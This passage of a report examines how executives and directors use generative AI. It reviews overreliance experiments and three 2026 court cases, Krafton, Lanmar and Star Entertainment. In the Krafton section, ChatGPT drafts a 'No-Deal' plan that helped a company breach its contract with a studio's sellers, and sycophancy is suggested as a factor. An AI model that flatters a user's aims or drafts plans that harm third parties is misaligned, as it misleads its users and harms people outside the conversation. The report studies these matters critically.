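None of these differences is statistically significant, but the groups were too small to rule out a real effect. Under time pressure, the effect of AI on foresight could plausibly be anything from a loss of about 4 percentage points to a gain of about 25. All 348 people also judged the same pair of ventures. If the chatbot happened to list good points about the bottle, it would look helpful here but might mislead people about another pair.

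The trial gives clearer evidence on how people thought. Without a time limit, AI users covered more than nine categories of pros and cons across the two ventures, such as costs, competition and funding, while those without AI covered about four. But AI users listed fewer points in each category, and their longer lists did not clearly lead to better choices. They also felt more overloaded with information and, even without a deadline, more pressed for time. They felt less ownership of their lists and remembered less of what they had written themselves. Under the time limit, participants recalled an average of 1.99 of their own points without AI and 1.44 with it.

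This loss matters for accountability regardless of its effect on accuracy. Directors may have to explain an acquisition to shareholders or a judge years later, and a director who took a list of reasons from a model may struggle to say which ones led to the decision.

### Forecasting one share price

*Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reported a more discouraging result. Nearly 300 managers and executives saw a recent price chart for the chip-maker Nvidia and forecast its share price a month later. Half of them then consulted ChatGPT while the others talked to colleagues in small groups, and everyone made a second forecast.

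*AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that managers who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT users' second forecasts proved less accurate than their first, while the other group's second forecasts proved more accurate. ChatGPT users also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the researchers treated as a sign of overconfidence. This is a weak measure, because someone who copies a figure from ChatGPT may copy its decimals too.

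The larger weakness is that the experiment had only one outcome, a single share price in a single month. Suppose that both groups began with an average forecast of $130 and moved to $135.11 with ChatGPT and $127.80 after talking to colleagues. If the price ended at $120, the ChatGPT group would miss by $15.11 and the other group by $7.80. If it ended at $140, the ChatGPT group would miss by $4.89 and the other group by $12.20, and the same behaviour would have led to the conclusion that talking to colleagues makes forecasts worse. Three hundred people are enough to show how the two groups changed their minds, but one outcome is not enough to show which group generally forecasts better.

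The finding that ChatGPT users became more optimistic is better supported. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, asked language models to forecast short-term returns from past ones. The models were too optimistic overall and extrapolated trends too far, although the returns of individual shares tend to reverse. A steeply rising chart like Nvidia's makes this error likely. In the executives' experiment, ChatGPT also had no live market data to compare with the chart.

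Even so, AI may not account for the whole increase, because nobody in the Nvidia experiment revised a forecast alone. In the food-waste trial, managers who revised their plans without help still raised their estimates of success by about five points. Parra-Moyano and colleagues recommend combining AI with human discussion. Their Nvidia experiment makes this plausible but did not test it, since participants consulted either ChatGPT or colleagues, but not both.

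### How often people follow a wrong answer

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,372 people that controlled whether the model was right, which none of the experiments above did. They used puzzles in which a tempting answer is wrong. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. Participants could consult a GPT-4o assistant on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

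In the first experiment, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had access to the assistant. Those with access consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. People without AI solved 46% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71% when the assistant was set to be right and 32% when it was set to be wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt a model's answer with hardly any scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task, such as a calculation, but keep thinking about the whole. The distinction is useful, but the answers recorded in an experiment do not always show which of the two occurred. Someone who thinks hard about a model's explanation and finds it convincing gives the same wrong answer as someone who copies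 the model's answer.

Following the assistant was reasonable on average. If half of its answers were right, people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, slightly more than people without it. The wrong answers did limited harm because many people would have given them anyway. More troublingly, the assistant raised average confidence by about 12 points, from 65% to 77%, but accuracy by only about 5 points. Confidence was not clearly lower among people who had received more wrong answers.

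In the second experiment, a 30-second limit made people worse at the puzzles, with or without AI, but did not clearly change how well they told good advice from bad. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42% of the assistant's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed slightly more of its right answers, 92% instead of 88%, so they were better at judging when to trust it.

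The AI also helped less when participants tried harder. With payment and feedback, they solved 64% of the puzzles they faced without AI and 63% of those on which they could use it. An assistant that is wrong half the time is little help to people who are trying hard. Real models are right much more often on many tasks, and strategic questions rarely have one right answer, so these percentages do not apply to board papers. The experiments still show that an explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer even when a few minutes of thought would expose the error.

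### When doubt lowers accuracy

More scepticism is not a full solution for managers, because it also leads people to reject good advice. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes this underreliance as the opposite of overreliance, and notes that people may avoid a system altogether after seeing it make mistakes.

Suppose that a model answers 90% of questions correctly. A careful user corrects half of its errors but also replaces 10% of its right answers with wrong ones. Of every 100 answers, the user rescues 5 and spoils 9, so accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. In general,

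accuracy with the user = a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

where a is the share of the model's answers that are right, w the share of right answers that the user wrongly replaces, and c the share of wrong answers that the user corrects. In the example this gives 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86. The user improves on the model only when

c ÷ w > a ÷ (1 − a)

If the model is right 90% of the time, c must be more than nine times w, but in the example it is only five times w. Critics of a more accurate model have to be more selective. If the model is right 98% of the time, c must be more than 49 times w.

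The participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones well enough to improve on a good model. They rejected wrong answers 2.8 times as often as right ones in the first experiment, and 5.4 times as often in the third when they were given payment and feedback. If people rejected answers at the same rates from a model that is right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 85% and 87%, below the model's own 90%, even if they corrected every error they rejected. People would probably reject fewer answers from a model that seldom erred, so these figures illustrate the problem and are not a forecast of what managers would do.

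Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally, which a firm should not do. In the 86% example, the doubting user catches five of the model's errors per hundred answers but wrongly rejects nine sound answers. Doubt still reduces the total loss if accepting a false answer costs more than 1.8 times as much as rejecting a sound one. If the first mistake costs €2 million and the second €500,000, for example, a user who accepts everything loses €20 million per hundred answers and the doubting user loses €14.5 million. A firm considering acquisitions may reasonably accept lower accuracy to avoid a few disastrous purchases, but this may not be reasonable for a firm that uses a model to sort routine enquiries.

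Verification can also improve accuracy, because it gives the user a reason to reject one answer and keep another. If the user in the example looked things up instead of going by instinct, and wrongly replaced only 2% of right answers, accuracy would rise to 93%. The break-even rule for checks determines whether looking things up is worthwhile.

People using a model can also do worse than the model alone for reasons other than doubt. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, cite a medical experiment by Bean and colleagues with 1,298 members of the public. Language models working alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than people using their usual sources. The problem could be what users told the model or what they took from its reply. A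 firm that buys a model because of its test scores should therefore also test how well its own staff perform when using it.

### Warnings, highlighting, explanations and sources

Under this formula, a good remedy makes users reject more wrong answers without making them reject more right ones. Blanchard and colleagues reviewed 18 relevant studies. They were mainly interested in AI advisers that organisations offer to customers, patients or staff, but most of the studies took place in other settings, such as search, quizzes and writing tasks. The reviewers treat scepticism, the realisation that an answer may need checking, as a separate step before verification and reliance. Nearly all the studies measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification.

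A general warning is the easiest remedy to provide and one of the weakest. Kıyak and colleagues showed medical students a notice saying "ChatGPT can make mistakes", and the students took its diagnostic advice about as readily as those who saw no warning. Spearing and colleagues lowered people's trust in AI as a source, but specific pieces of AI-generated misinformation influenced them as much as before. This is understandable, because someone who knows that 5% of a model's statements are false still doesn't know which ones, so each statement looks 95% likely to be true.

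Highlighting is meant to solve this by marking the words the model is least certain about. Bo and colleagues tested it with 400 people, using questions from the American law school admission test and tasks that involved estimating numbers from images. They also tested a permanent disclaimer, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. According to Blanchard and colleagues, each of the three reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the experiment, but they generally did not make people better at telling good advice from bad. Some groups even became more confident after relying on the model when they should not have. This is the problem in the 86% example, since such remedies may reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance.

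In a large 2025 experiment, Kim and colleagues found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when there were links to sources or when a wrong explanation visibly contradicted itself. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. The effect probably depends on the task, because an explanation can also make checking easier. *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*, a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, used mazes, where tracing a suggested route takes seconds. An explanation of why two companies would fit well together may contain nothing that a reader can test.

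Source links have limits in business. They help only if someone opens them, and a model can attach a real source to a claim that the source does not support. They also do not help when the facts are right but the advice is bad.

Giving users more specific information about a model's weaknesses looks promising. Cabrera and colleagues told users where an AI system tended to fail, and in three kinds of task the users became better at finding its errors and deciding when to rely on it. Steyvers and colleagues reworded models' explanations to match the models' internal confidence, which narrowed the gap between the models' perceived and actual accuracy. In a board paper, a note that the model often misstates private companies' debts should therefore help more than a footer saying that AI can make mistakes. To write such a note, someone in the firm first has to record where the model makes errors.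 Blanchard and colleagues caution that no study they reviewed compared risky with less risky kinds of content in the same experiment, so nobody has yet shown that people check the risky kinds more.

Asking users whether they were careful is less informative than recording what they do. In an experiment on choosing cars by Spatharioti and colleagues, people who searched with a language model were more satisfied even when their decisions were less accurate. Liu and colleagues planted plausible falsehoods in a model's replies to 77 people and studied the logs. Those who relied on the model too much often copied whole paragraphs, didn't read the task properly and returned to the model repeatedly. Some accepted a falsehood even after hesitating over it. A firm could look for similar signs, such as board papers that reproduce a model's paragraphs unchanged, though such monitoring would need rules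 to protect staff.

Among these experiments, discernment improved most with Shaw and Nave's combination of payment and feedback, which they did not test separately. Firms already pay managers for results, but feedback on a strategic decision may take years, and by then it is hard to tell whether the model's advice was to blame. A firm could provide faster feedback by having managers practise on old board papers with planted errors, including a false market figure and a missing option, and telling them straight afterwards which errors they had missed and which sound claims they had wrongly rejected. None of these studies tried this with managers, so a firm would have to measure how often managers made each kind of mistake before and after the training to know whether it worked.

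## A takeover plan drafted with ChatGPT: Fortis Advisors v. Krafton

The managers in these experiments had little or nothing to lose from a bad decision. In June 2025, the chief executive of Krafton, a South Korean video game company, consulted ChatGPT about avoiding a payment of up to $250 million, and Krafton then carried out most of a plan that ChatGPT drafted. The dispute went to trial in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears many American company cases without a jury. In *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) reconstructed the events from internal messages and sworn testimony, so her opinion shows how a senior executive used a model in a high-stakes decision.

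### A price that depended on revenue

In October 2021, Krafton bought Unknown Worlds, the American studio behind the underwater survival game *Subnautica*. It paid $500 million at once and promised up to $250 million more as an earnout, a later payment to the sellers that depends on how the business performs. The measure was the studio's revenue in its best four consecutive quarters up to the end of 2025, and the sellers could extend the period by six months. Above a threshold of $69.8 million, Krafton owed $3.12 for each further dollar:

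earnout = 3.12 × (revenue − $69.8 million), up to $250 million

In May 2025, Krafton's finance team projected an earnout of $191.8 million in its base scenario, assuming the studio released *Subnautica 2* in August. Dividing the earnout by 3.12 gives about $61.5 million of revenue above the threshold, or total revenue of about $131 million. The payment would reach its cap when revenue reached about $150 million.

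Between the threshold and the cap, each extra dollar of revenue cost Krafton more than three dollars. An expert witness, Ryan Bubb, testified that this gave Krafton a reason to delay new games, and that the sellers' main protection was a clause on operational control. The clause left the founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and the studio's manager, Ted Gill, in charge of matters such as product launches as long as any of them worked there. Krafton could dismiss them only for serious misconduct, such as a felony or intentional dishonesty.

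Removing the three would not have cancelled the earnout either. Each voluntary departure would have reduced the revenue counted toward it by $1 million, so if all three had resigned, the payment would have fallen by about $9.4 million, or 5% of the projected sum.

### From a warning to a takeover

Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, had led the acquisition and feared that paying the earnout would make him look like a "pushover". An internal analysis valued the studio at about $93.5 million, less than half the projected payment. Kim began considering dismissing the three executives.

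On 2 June, Maria Park, Krafton's head of corporate development, warned Kim against it in a Slack message. She wrote that if the studio met its sales goal, Krafton would very probably still owe the earnout, even after a dismissal with cause, and might also face a lawsuit and damage to its reputation. Kim then turned to ChatGPT. He told Park that ChatGPT was starting to answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel, and complained that under this contract Krafton could "only be dragged around". Moments later, Park sent him the clause on operational control.

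Kim kept pursuing the idea and, at ChatGPT's suggestion, formed a task force, "Project X", to negotiate a deal on the earnout or take over the studio. When he asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed, it produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim shared with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of the strategy's recommendations over the next month.

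| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Keep telling fans that quality and their trust come first | Posted a message on the studio's websites without involving the studio, falsely stating that the founders were considering an invitation to lead the new game |
| Lock down publishing rights and access to the code | Locked the studio out of Steam, the largest online shop for its PC games, so that it could not release *Subnautica 2* |
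| Prepare materials for a legal defence | Sent the founders a letter demanding that they return to their old roles, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |

The lockout forced Gill to negotiate, but the talks stalled. On 27 June, Yoon wrote to Kim that a takeover might be easier, and Kim replied, "Set a date." On 1 July, Krafton sent all three executives dismissal letters, giving as its only reason that they intended to release the game too early. But Krafton's own creative director had favoured a release within the year, and the employee it had assigned to support the studio had told a colleague that people seemed to be inventing excuses not to pay.

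### A ruling about a contract

Fortis Advisors, which represents the studio's former shareholders, sued Krafton on 10 July 2025. By the trial in November, Krafton no longer relied on the early release to justify the dismissals. It argued instead that Cleveland and McGuire had secretly abandoned their jobs and that all three executives had copied confidential files. Will had to decide whether either amounted to an "intentional act of dishonesty", which she took to require an aim to deceive.

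Krafton knew about the founders' reduced roles, processed their new salaries and supported Cleveland's work on a *Subnautica* film, so Will found no deception. After another of the studio's games failed, Cleveland worked about four hours a week on the film, and McGuire turned to research on how games could benefit society. Each had cut his salary from nearly $400,000 to $100,000.

Krafton had a better argument about the copied files. Cleveland and McGuire had together downloaded about 172,000 files. When a colleague noticed that Gill had also made a large download, Gill replied that he was "just backing a few things up". Will called the downloads wrong, but accepted that the three had feared a lockout and wanted to protect the studio's work. She also noted that they kept the files confidential and returned them.

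Krafton also could not freely change its reasons for the dismissals. An employer that knew of a ground for dismissal but did not use it usually cannot raise it later in court, which ruled out the argument about the founders' roles. An employer that discovers misconduct only after a dismissal must prove that it would have dismissed the person for that misconduct alone. Krafton's executives testified that they would have done so over the downloads, but Will did not believe them. She cited Kim's remark about ChatGPT's answer and the "No-Deal" strategy as part of the evidence that Krafton's real concern in June had been the earnout.

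Finally, Krafton argued that the three had forfeited control by failing to run the studio in its usual way. Will judged this by the studio's practice as a whole, not by the founders' working hours. The studio was still releasing unfinished games to players and improving them with the players' comments, as it always had.

Krafton therefore lost because it dismissed the executives without cause and took control that the contract had given them. It would still have breached the contract if a consultant had written the plan. The chats damaged Krafton's credibility, but its motive had no bearing on whether the three executives had been dishonest, and it had already lost on that question. *How a Buyer’s AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger, therefore overstates the chats' role in Krafton's defeat, at least in its title.

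### Reinstatement and settlement

Will ordered Krafton to reinstate Gill as the studio's chief executive, restore his access to Steam and leave the timing of the release to him. She did not reinstate the founders, because the control clause required only one of the three to be employed. Because Gill had been out of office for 258 days, she moved the earnout deadline from 31 December 2025 to 15 September 2026 and let the sellers extend it to 15 March 2027. In a second phase of the case, the court would decide whether Krafton had wrongly reduced the earnout and owed damages.

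That phase never produced a ruling. Krafton said in a statement published by Wccftech that it disagreed with the decision and was evaluating its options. One day after the decision, however, it announced a May release, and PC Gamer's *Subnautica 2 set for early access release in May* took its statement as a sign that it would not challenge Gill's return. Krafton appears not to have appealed. The announcement caused a new dispute because Gill was supposed to decide the timing. According to Windows Central's *Subnautica 2 devs have more legal beef with publisher Krafton*, Gill's lawyers asked the court to penalise Krafton for disobeying the order, while Krafton maintained that Gill had full control.

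The game sold more than four million copies and earned an estimated $100 million in its first week, according to The Next Web's *Krafton agrees to pay Subnautica 2 bonuses* (2026). If all of that counted as the studio's revenue, one week's sales would have produced an earnout of about $94 million. The earnout would be lower if the contract counts revenue only after shops such as Steam take their share.

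Fortis withdrew the lawsuit on 30 June 2026 because the parties had settled. Inven Global's *KRAFTON Resolves Management Dispute with 'Subnautica' Developer Unknown Worlds* reports that the parties did not disclose the amount. Gill, who left the studio as part of the deal, described some of the terms in an interview that The Next Web summarises. He said that everyone at the studio, including recent hires, will share in the bonuses, and that the developers of *Subnautica 2* will receive "significantly more" than the 2021 agreement provided. Without the amount, outsiders cannot tell whether Krafton's resistance cost it more than the $191.8 million it had hoped to avoid paying.

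### Going past an unwelcome answer

ChatGPT's answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel agreed with Park's warning and with the contract, so the case is a poor example of hallucination. Kim rejected this sound answer and then followed a harmful plan from the same model, which is the reverse of calibrated trust. Like many executives in Capgemini's survey, he went back to the AI after it contradicted him, but he asked a different question.

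The question changed from whether the contract let Krafton cancel the earnout to what Krafton should do if negotiations failed. The second question was about tactics and assumed that Krafton would keep resisting. A model can answer it fluently without returning to the first. This is a framing error, and sycophancy may have made it worse.

Nobody can check how much ChatGPT contributed, because Kim deleted the chat containing its answer that the earnout would be difficult to cancel. His remark that ChatGPT was "now" starting to give this answer suggests that earlier answers may have been more encouraging. ChatGPT's answers may also have included warnings that Kim ignored.

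Only some of what went wrong came from ChatGPT. Kim was already considering the dismissals before ChatGPT gave him this answer, and the recommendations that Will quotes do not include them. But ChatGPT did recommend locking down the publishing rights, which became part of Krafton's breach. Comparing the plan with the clause that Park had sent would have exposed the problem, because the clause gave the three executives control over launches. Fact-checking the plan would have missed it, since "lock down publishing rights" is an instruction, not a factual claim.

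Krafton had people who could make that comparison. Its legal department drafted the letter to the founders. A rule requiring a person to review AI output would therefore have achieved little by itself, because the reviewer would also have needed the authority to stop a plan the chief executive wanted.

### Why a chat can become evidence

In American civil cases, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. These documents can include chatbot conversations, which can be more revealing than most records because an executive may ask a model bluntly for something they would phrase carefully in an e-mail to colleagues. Kim wrote messages about avoiding a payment a month before Krafton sent dismissal letters about the quality of a game.

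Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT conversations. Some of their contents still reached the court, because he had repeated one answer to Park and shared the "No-Deal" strategy with Yoon in messages that survived. Court rules normally require a company that expects a lawsuit to preserve relevant records, and a judge may assume that missing ones were unfavourable. Will noted the deletion in a footnote to her opinion, which imposed no penalty for it.

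Companies usually try to keep such material out of a trial by claiming legal privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Sidley, warns that executives' direct use of AI may not be privileged if it does not involve legal advice from counsel. Because a chatbot is not a lawyer, an executive who privately asks ChatGPT how to escape a contract has a weak claim to privilege, even though the same question to the company's lawyer would usually be protected.

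Price Benowitz's *Delaware Court Hammers Earnout Evasion* goes further, calling the case another decision showing that AI research is open to discovery even when it concerns legal strategy. The opinion does not establish this, because Will relied on the surviving messages without ruling on whether privilege could have protected them. Another company could still claim privilege.

The argument would be stronger if a lawyer had used the model, or had asked the executive to use it to prepare information for legal advice. American law also gives some protection to material prepared for expected litigation. That protection may be hard to apply to the "No-Deal" strategy, which combined preparations for a legal defence with the conduct that led to the lawsuit. If the provider's terms allow it to read or reuse conversations, an opponent may also argue that the user never kept them confidential. An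 executive who pastes a lawyer's memo into such a service may put the memo's own protection at risk.

An executive with a question about the company's legal position should therefore ask a lawyer first and let the lawyer decide whether to use a model. For other business questions, it is safer to assume that a judge may read the chat. A chat log can sometimes help a manager, because people who used AI in the timed venture experiment remembered fewer of their own reasons. If the manager asked for objections, checked them and changed the plan, the log could later show how the manager reached the decision.

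## What directors must judge for themselves: two Australian rulings

Krafton broke its contractual promises. Company law also imposes duties that apply regardless of a company's contracts, and in 2026 two Australian courts discussed AI in cases about those duties. In one, two directors followed a plan from ChatGPT, and the judge ordered the sale of their company. In the other, the judge commented on directors who read AI summaries of board papers, although this did not determine anyone's liability.

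### A co-owner treated as an employee

Lanmar, a defence consulting firm in Canberra with about 40 employees, had three directors: Drew Landes, Martin Drebber and Peter O'Connor. Each controlled a third of the shares through his own company. *When artificial intelligence and the law collide*, by Cole and Cooper, gives the fullest account of how they fell out. In early 2025, while Lanmar was preparing a bid for a large naval contract, Drebber and O'Connor concluded that Landes was contributing too little. Their text messages included the remark that he "needs to go".

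They asked ChatGPT how to deal with him. It produced an "HR problem resolution" plan for handling an underperforming employee. Some of the steps, such as moving business opportunities to companies that did not include Landes, could have put the two men in breach of their own duties to Lanmar. The last step was to take Landes out of daily management and make him "more of a passive shareholder", so the plan treated him as an employee even though it described him as an owner.

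Landes pointed out the mistake himself. According to Australasian Lawyer's *NSW Supreme Court orders Lanmar directors to sell firm*, Drebber and O'Connor presented the plan to him at a meeting, and he replied in writing that he was a director, not an employee. They carried on, and over the following months they hired staff without him, shut him out of the naval bid, told the company's bankers not to speak to him and demanded that he hand over the finances. In May 2025 they outvoted him to defer dividends and bonuses.

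Landes's company sued for oppression, which in Australian law means commercially unfair treatment of a shareholder. Justice Ashley Black of the Supreme Court of New South Wales ruled in its favour on 10 July 2026, in *In the matter of Lanmar Pty Ltd (No 2)*. Shutting an owner out of management can be oppressive if the other owners do not offer them a reasonable way to sell their stake. Drebber and O'Connor's offers would have required Landes to give up his shares and board seat at once and wait at least 18 months for full payment. Black also found that stopping the dividends was oppressive. He accepted that the two men probably believed Landes was underperforming, but that belief did not make their treatment of him fair.

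Landes wanted the other two to buy his share. They had earlier refused his proposed price of A$8.1 million, which valued the whole company at about A$24 million. Black rejected both sides' expert valuations, so he had no reliable price for a buyout. Although Landes won the case, Black appointed a receiver to sell all the shares, including Landes's, on the open market while Lanmar kept trading.

Drebber and O'Connor already wanted Landes out when they consulted ChatGPT, so Cole and Cooper overstate its part when they call the treatment of Landes as an employee the "ultimate catalyst for the entire dispute". The more serious flaw was that the plan lacked a fair offer for Landes's shares. A plan that started from company law would have included one, and Cole and Cooper think it might have won the case for the defendants. Like the missing distributor in the Polish example, this is an error of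 framing, and a company lawyer would probably have noticed it quickly. Black wrote that ChatGPT "did not prove to be a prudent choice of adviser" on Australian corporate law, and noted that Drebber and O'Connor had not taken legal advice.

Neely (2026), in *AI in the boardroom*, reports that ChatGPT made a second error by citing a nonexistent clause in the company's constitution (its internal rulebook). Neely's source is a note by the law firm Clayton Utz. Cole and Cooper and Australasian Lawyer both describe ChatGPT's mistakes, but neither mentions an invented clause, so the claim is unconfirmed. The finding of oppression, as they explain it, does not depend on this error.

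### Board papers read through summaries

*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier* concerned how the leaders of Star Entertainment, a casino operator, handled the risk of money laundering and other crime. The commission (ASIC), which regulates Australian companies, sued several executives and seven non-executive directors, who sat on the board but did not manage the business.

In March 2026, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that Star Entertainment's chief executive, Matthias Bekier, had breached his duty of care in four of seven alleged instances, and that ASIC had proved all three of its claims against the general counsel, Paula Martin (Hanrahan, *ASIC and The Star*, 2026). In June, he imposed a penalty of A$700,000 and a six-year disqualification on Bekier, and a penalty of A$400,000 and a seven-year disqualification on Martin (Halstead, Brolsma and colleagues,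 *ASIC v Bekier*, 2026). But he dismissed the claims against all seven non-executive directors (ASIC, *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, 2026), so Neely's description of the case as "a finding against a casino board" is wrong.

AI came up because some directors pleaded "information overload", arguing that nobody could have absorbed everything in their board papers, as Fasken's *AI in the boardroom* (2026) explains. Lee had some sympathy, and in remarks quoted in AICD's *AI and board reporting* he compared the modern board pack to "an electronic publishing project", with summaries on top of summaries. He thought it would be naive to deny that many directors use AI informally to prepare for meetings. According to the Institute of Directors' *AI in the boardroom* (2026), he found "nothing objectionable" in using AI tools to help with board materials,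 but private reliance on "computer-generated distillations" without any agreed policy troubled him. He advised boards to adopt formal rules and reminded them that they can control the information they receive, which means they can ask management for shorter papers.

These remarks did not decide the case, so they do not bind later courts, though judges may find them persuasive. In *Directors' Duties in the AI Era* (2026), an article based on a lecture, Andrew Bell, Chief Justice of New South Wales, endorses Lee's call for controlled and transparent use. For the lecture, *Corporate responsibility and directors' duties in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bell's researchers read the public board charters of 21 of Australia's largest listed companies in April 2026, and none mentioned generative AI. Some of these companies have internal AI policies, so the survey shows only a lack of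 published board rules.

Lee did not have to decide what happens when a director reads only an AI summary and the summary leaves out a warning on page 400. The answer probably depends on what the warning is about. He held that non-executive directors may generally rely on management for operational matters, but cannot let management's advice replace their own attention to an important matter within the board's responsibilities.

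An earlier case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011), shows how demanding this can be. The directors of the Centro property group had approved accounts that listed large short-term debts as long-term. They had relied on staff and auditors, but Justice John Middleton held that they should have read and understood the accounts themselves. If a report from qualified accountants was no substitute for doing so, an AI summary is unlikely to be one. Relying on an AI summary of a routine report on office leases carries much less legal risk.

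### Good process and bad results

Under section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act, directors and officers have a duty of care, which means they must act as carefully as a reasonable person would in the same position and in a company in the same circumstances. Used alone, this test would be hard on anyone who takes business risks, since a failed acquisition nearly always looks careless afterwards. Courts therefore apply a business judgment rule, under which directors who informed themselves and acted in good faith are not liable just because a decision turned out badly.

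In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, the business judgment rule is a presumption in the directors' favour. *AI & The Business Judgment Rule* (Helleringer and Möslein, 2025) quotes it from a 1924 Delaware case, *Robinson v. Pittsburgh Oil Refining*. A shareholder who sues must overcome the presumption, for example by showing a conflict of interest or gross negligence in how the directors informed themselves. The classic example of gross negligence is *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985). The directors of Trans Union approved the company's sale at a two-hour meeting, relying largely on a 20-minute oral presentation. The Delaware Supreme Court held that they had not informed themselves adequately, even though the price was well above the market price of the shares.

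Australia's version, in section 180(2), has four conditions. The director must:

- make the judgment in good faith and for a proper purpose
- have no material personal interest in the matter
- be informed about it to the extent the director reasonably believes appropriate
- rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests

Courts currently expect the director to prove these conditions. The last one is lenient, because the director's reasoning need only be arguable, not convincing. The director must also have actually made a decision. According to Bell Gully's *Directors' duties*, Lee rejected Bekier's business judgment defence because Bekier had not consciously considered key matters.

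Bell considers it "extremely doubtful" that a director who simply adopts an AI recommendation could use the defence, since the rational belief has to be the director's own. This is convincing if the director can give no reason except that the model recommended it, but less so if the director reads the model's argument, tests it against other knowledge of the business and agrees. The reasoning is then the director's too, just as it would be if a colleague had proposed it.

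This may be difficult to prove years later. Neely suggests that the minutes should let a stranger distinguish the AI's analysis from the directors' reasoning. This standard is useful as long as the minutes record a discussion that took place. A secretary who asked a model to write plausible reasons afterwards would be creating false evidence.

Suppose two boards each approve a €50 million acquisition because of the same market estimate, which a model invented. The first board asks where the estimate came from and discusses what would happen if it were 30% too high. It is told that an analyst confirmed the estimate with two outside sources, but the analyst was mistaken. The second board reads a one-page summary and approves the purchase in ten minutes. The first board has a good defence in both Australia and Delaware, although its decision was just as wrong. The second has a weak defence in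 Australia and might also lose the presumption in Delaware.

Even so, the second board might pay nothing in Delaware. After *Van Gorkom*, the state changed its law to let companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness, and most large companies have done so. The exemption does not cover bad faith or disloyalty. If the exemption applies, the directors may lose their seats, but the company and its shareholders bear the cost of the invented estimate. The first board's shareholders bear that cost in either place. The business judgment rule leaves such losses with shareholders so that directors are not too afraid to take worthwhile risks.

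Some scholars think the duty to be informed will eventually require directors to use AI. Bell discusses Patrick O'Malley, who expects courts to ask whether directors used all the generative tools that could have added value, and Florian Möslein, who expects a duty to obtain AI predictions. They reason that as information becomes cheaper to collect, deciding without it becomes less reasonable. Bell agrees that consulting AI may help a director's defence, particularly in decisions involving large volumes of data, but thinks a duty to search everything available online may be too prescriptive. He thinks a board should ask whether it has enough reliable information for the decision.

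The evidence on strategic advice supports his caution. GPT-5 ranked new ventures well but managed a simulated battery company worse than the average MBA student, so a court could not easily say which decisions a careful director should consult a model about. The argument for a duty to use AI is stronger for narrower tasks, such as searching 10,000 contracts for a clause that a merger would trigger, where people can check what the software finds.

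### Can a model count as an adviser?

No director can check everything personally, so Australian and Delaware law both protect directors who reasonably rely on other people. The main provisions are section 189 of the Corporations Act and section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law.

| | Australia, section 189 | Delaware, section 141(e) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose information counts | Employees, professional advisers, experts, other directors and officers, board committees | Officers, employees, board committees, other persons with professional or expert competence; also company records |
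| Main conditions | Good faith, reasonable grounds for trusting an employee's or adviser's competence, and an independent assessment by the director | Good faith; for outside advisers, a reasonable belief in their competence and reasonable care in selecting them |
| Effect | Courts treat the reliance as reasonable unless someone proves otherwise | The director is "fully protected" |

A generative model does not fit the Australian list. It is not an employee, officer or committee member, and Bell points out that an expert must be a person who gave or prepared the advice. Delaware's statute also refers to "any other person", which, read naturally, excludes a model too.

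A director could try to avoid this problem by naming the provider as the adviser, because a company can be a legal person in both places. The argument is weak for a general chatbot, because OpenAI's expertise is in building models, not in valuing kitchen-equipment makers, and nobody at OpenAI prepared the valuation. It would be stronger for a specialist firm that sold a valuation system and took responsibility for its results.

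Directors can more easily defend relying on a person who used AI. Suppose a finance chief drafts a market analysis with Claude and presents it to the board. In Australia an employee has "given" the information, and in Delaware an officer has "presented" it, so both statutes can apply. The directors still need grounds for their trust. Bell suggests that directors in Australia who rely on an adviser's competence may also have to believe that the adviser is competent to use AI responsibly. He proposes that boards require management to state whether it used AI for a paper, how it obtained and verified the information, and whether it considers the information reliable.

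Such a rule would also make it harder for directors to benefit from not asking whether a paper came from an AI model. A director who does not know this may seem more justified in trusting the paper than one who knows and asks nothing further. As AI use becomes common, however, a court may decide that a careful director would have asked.

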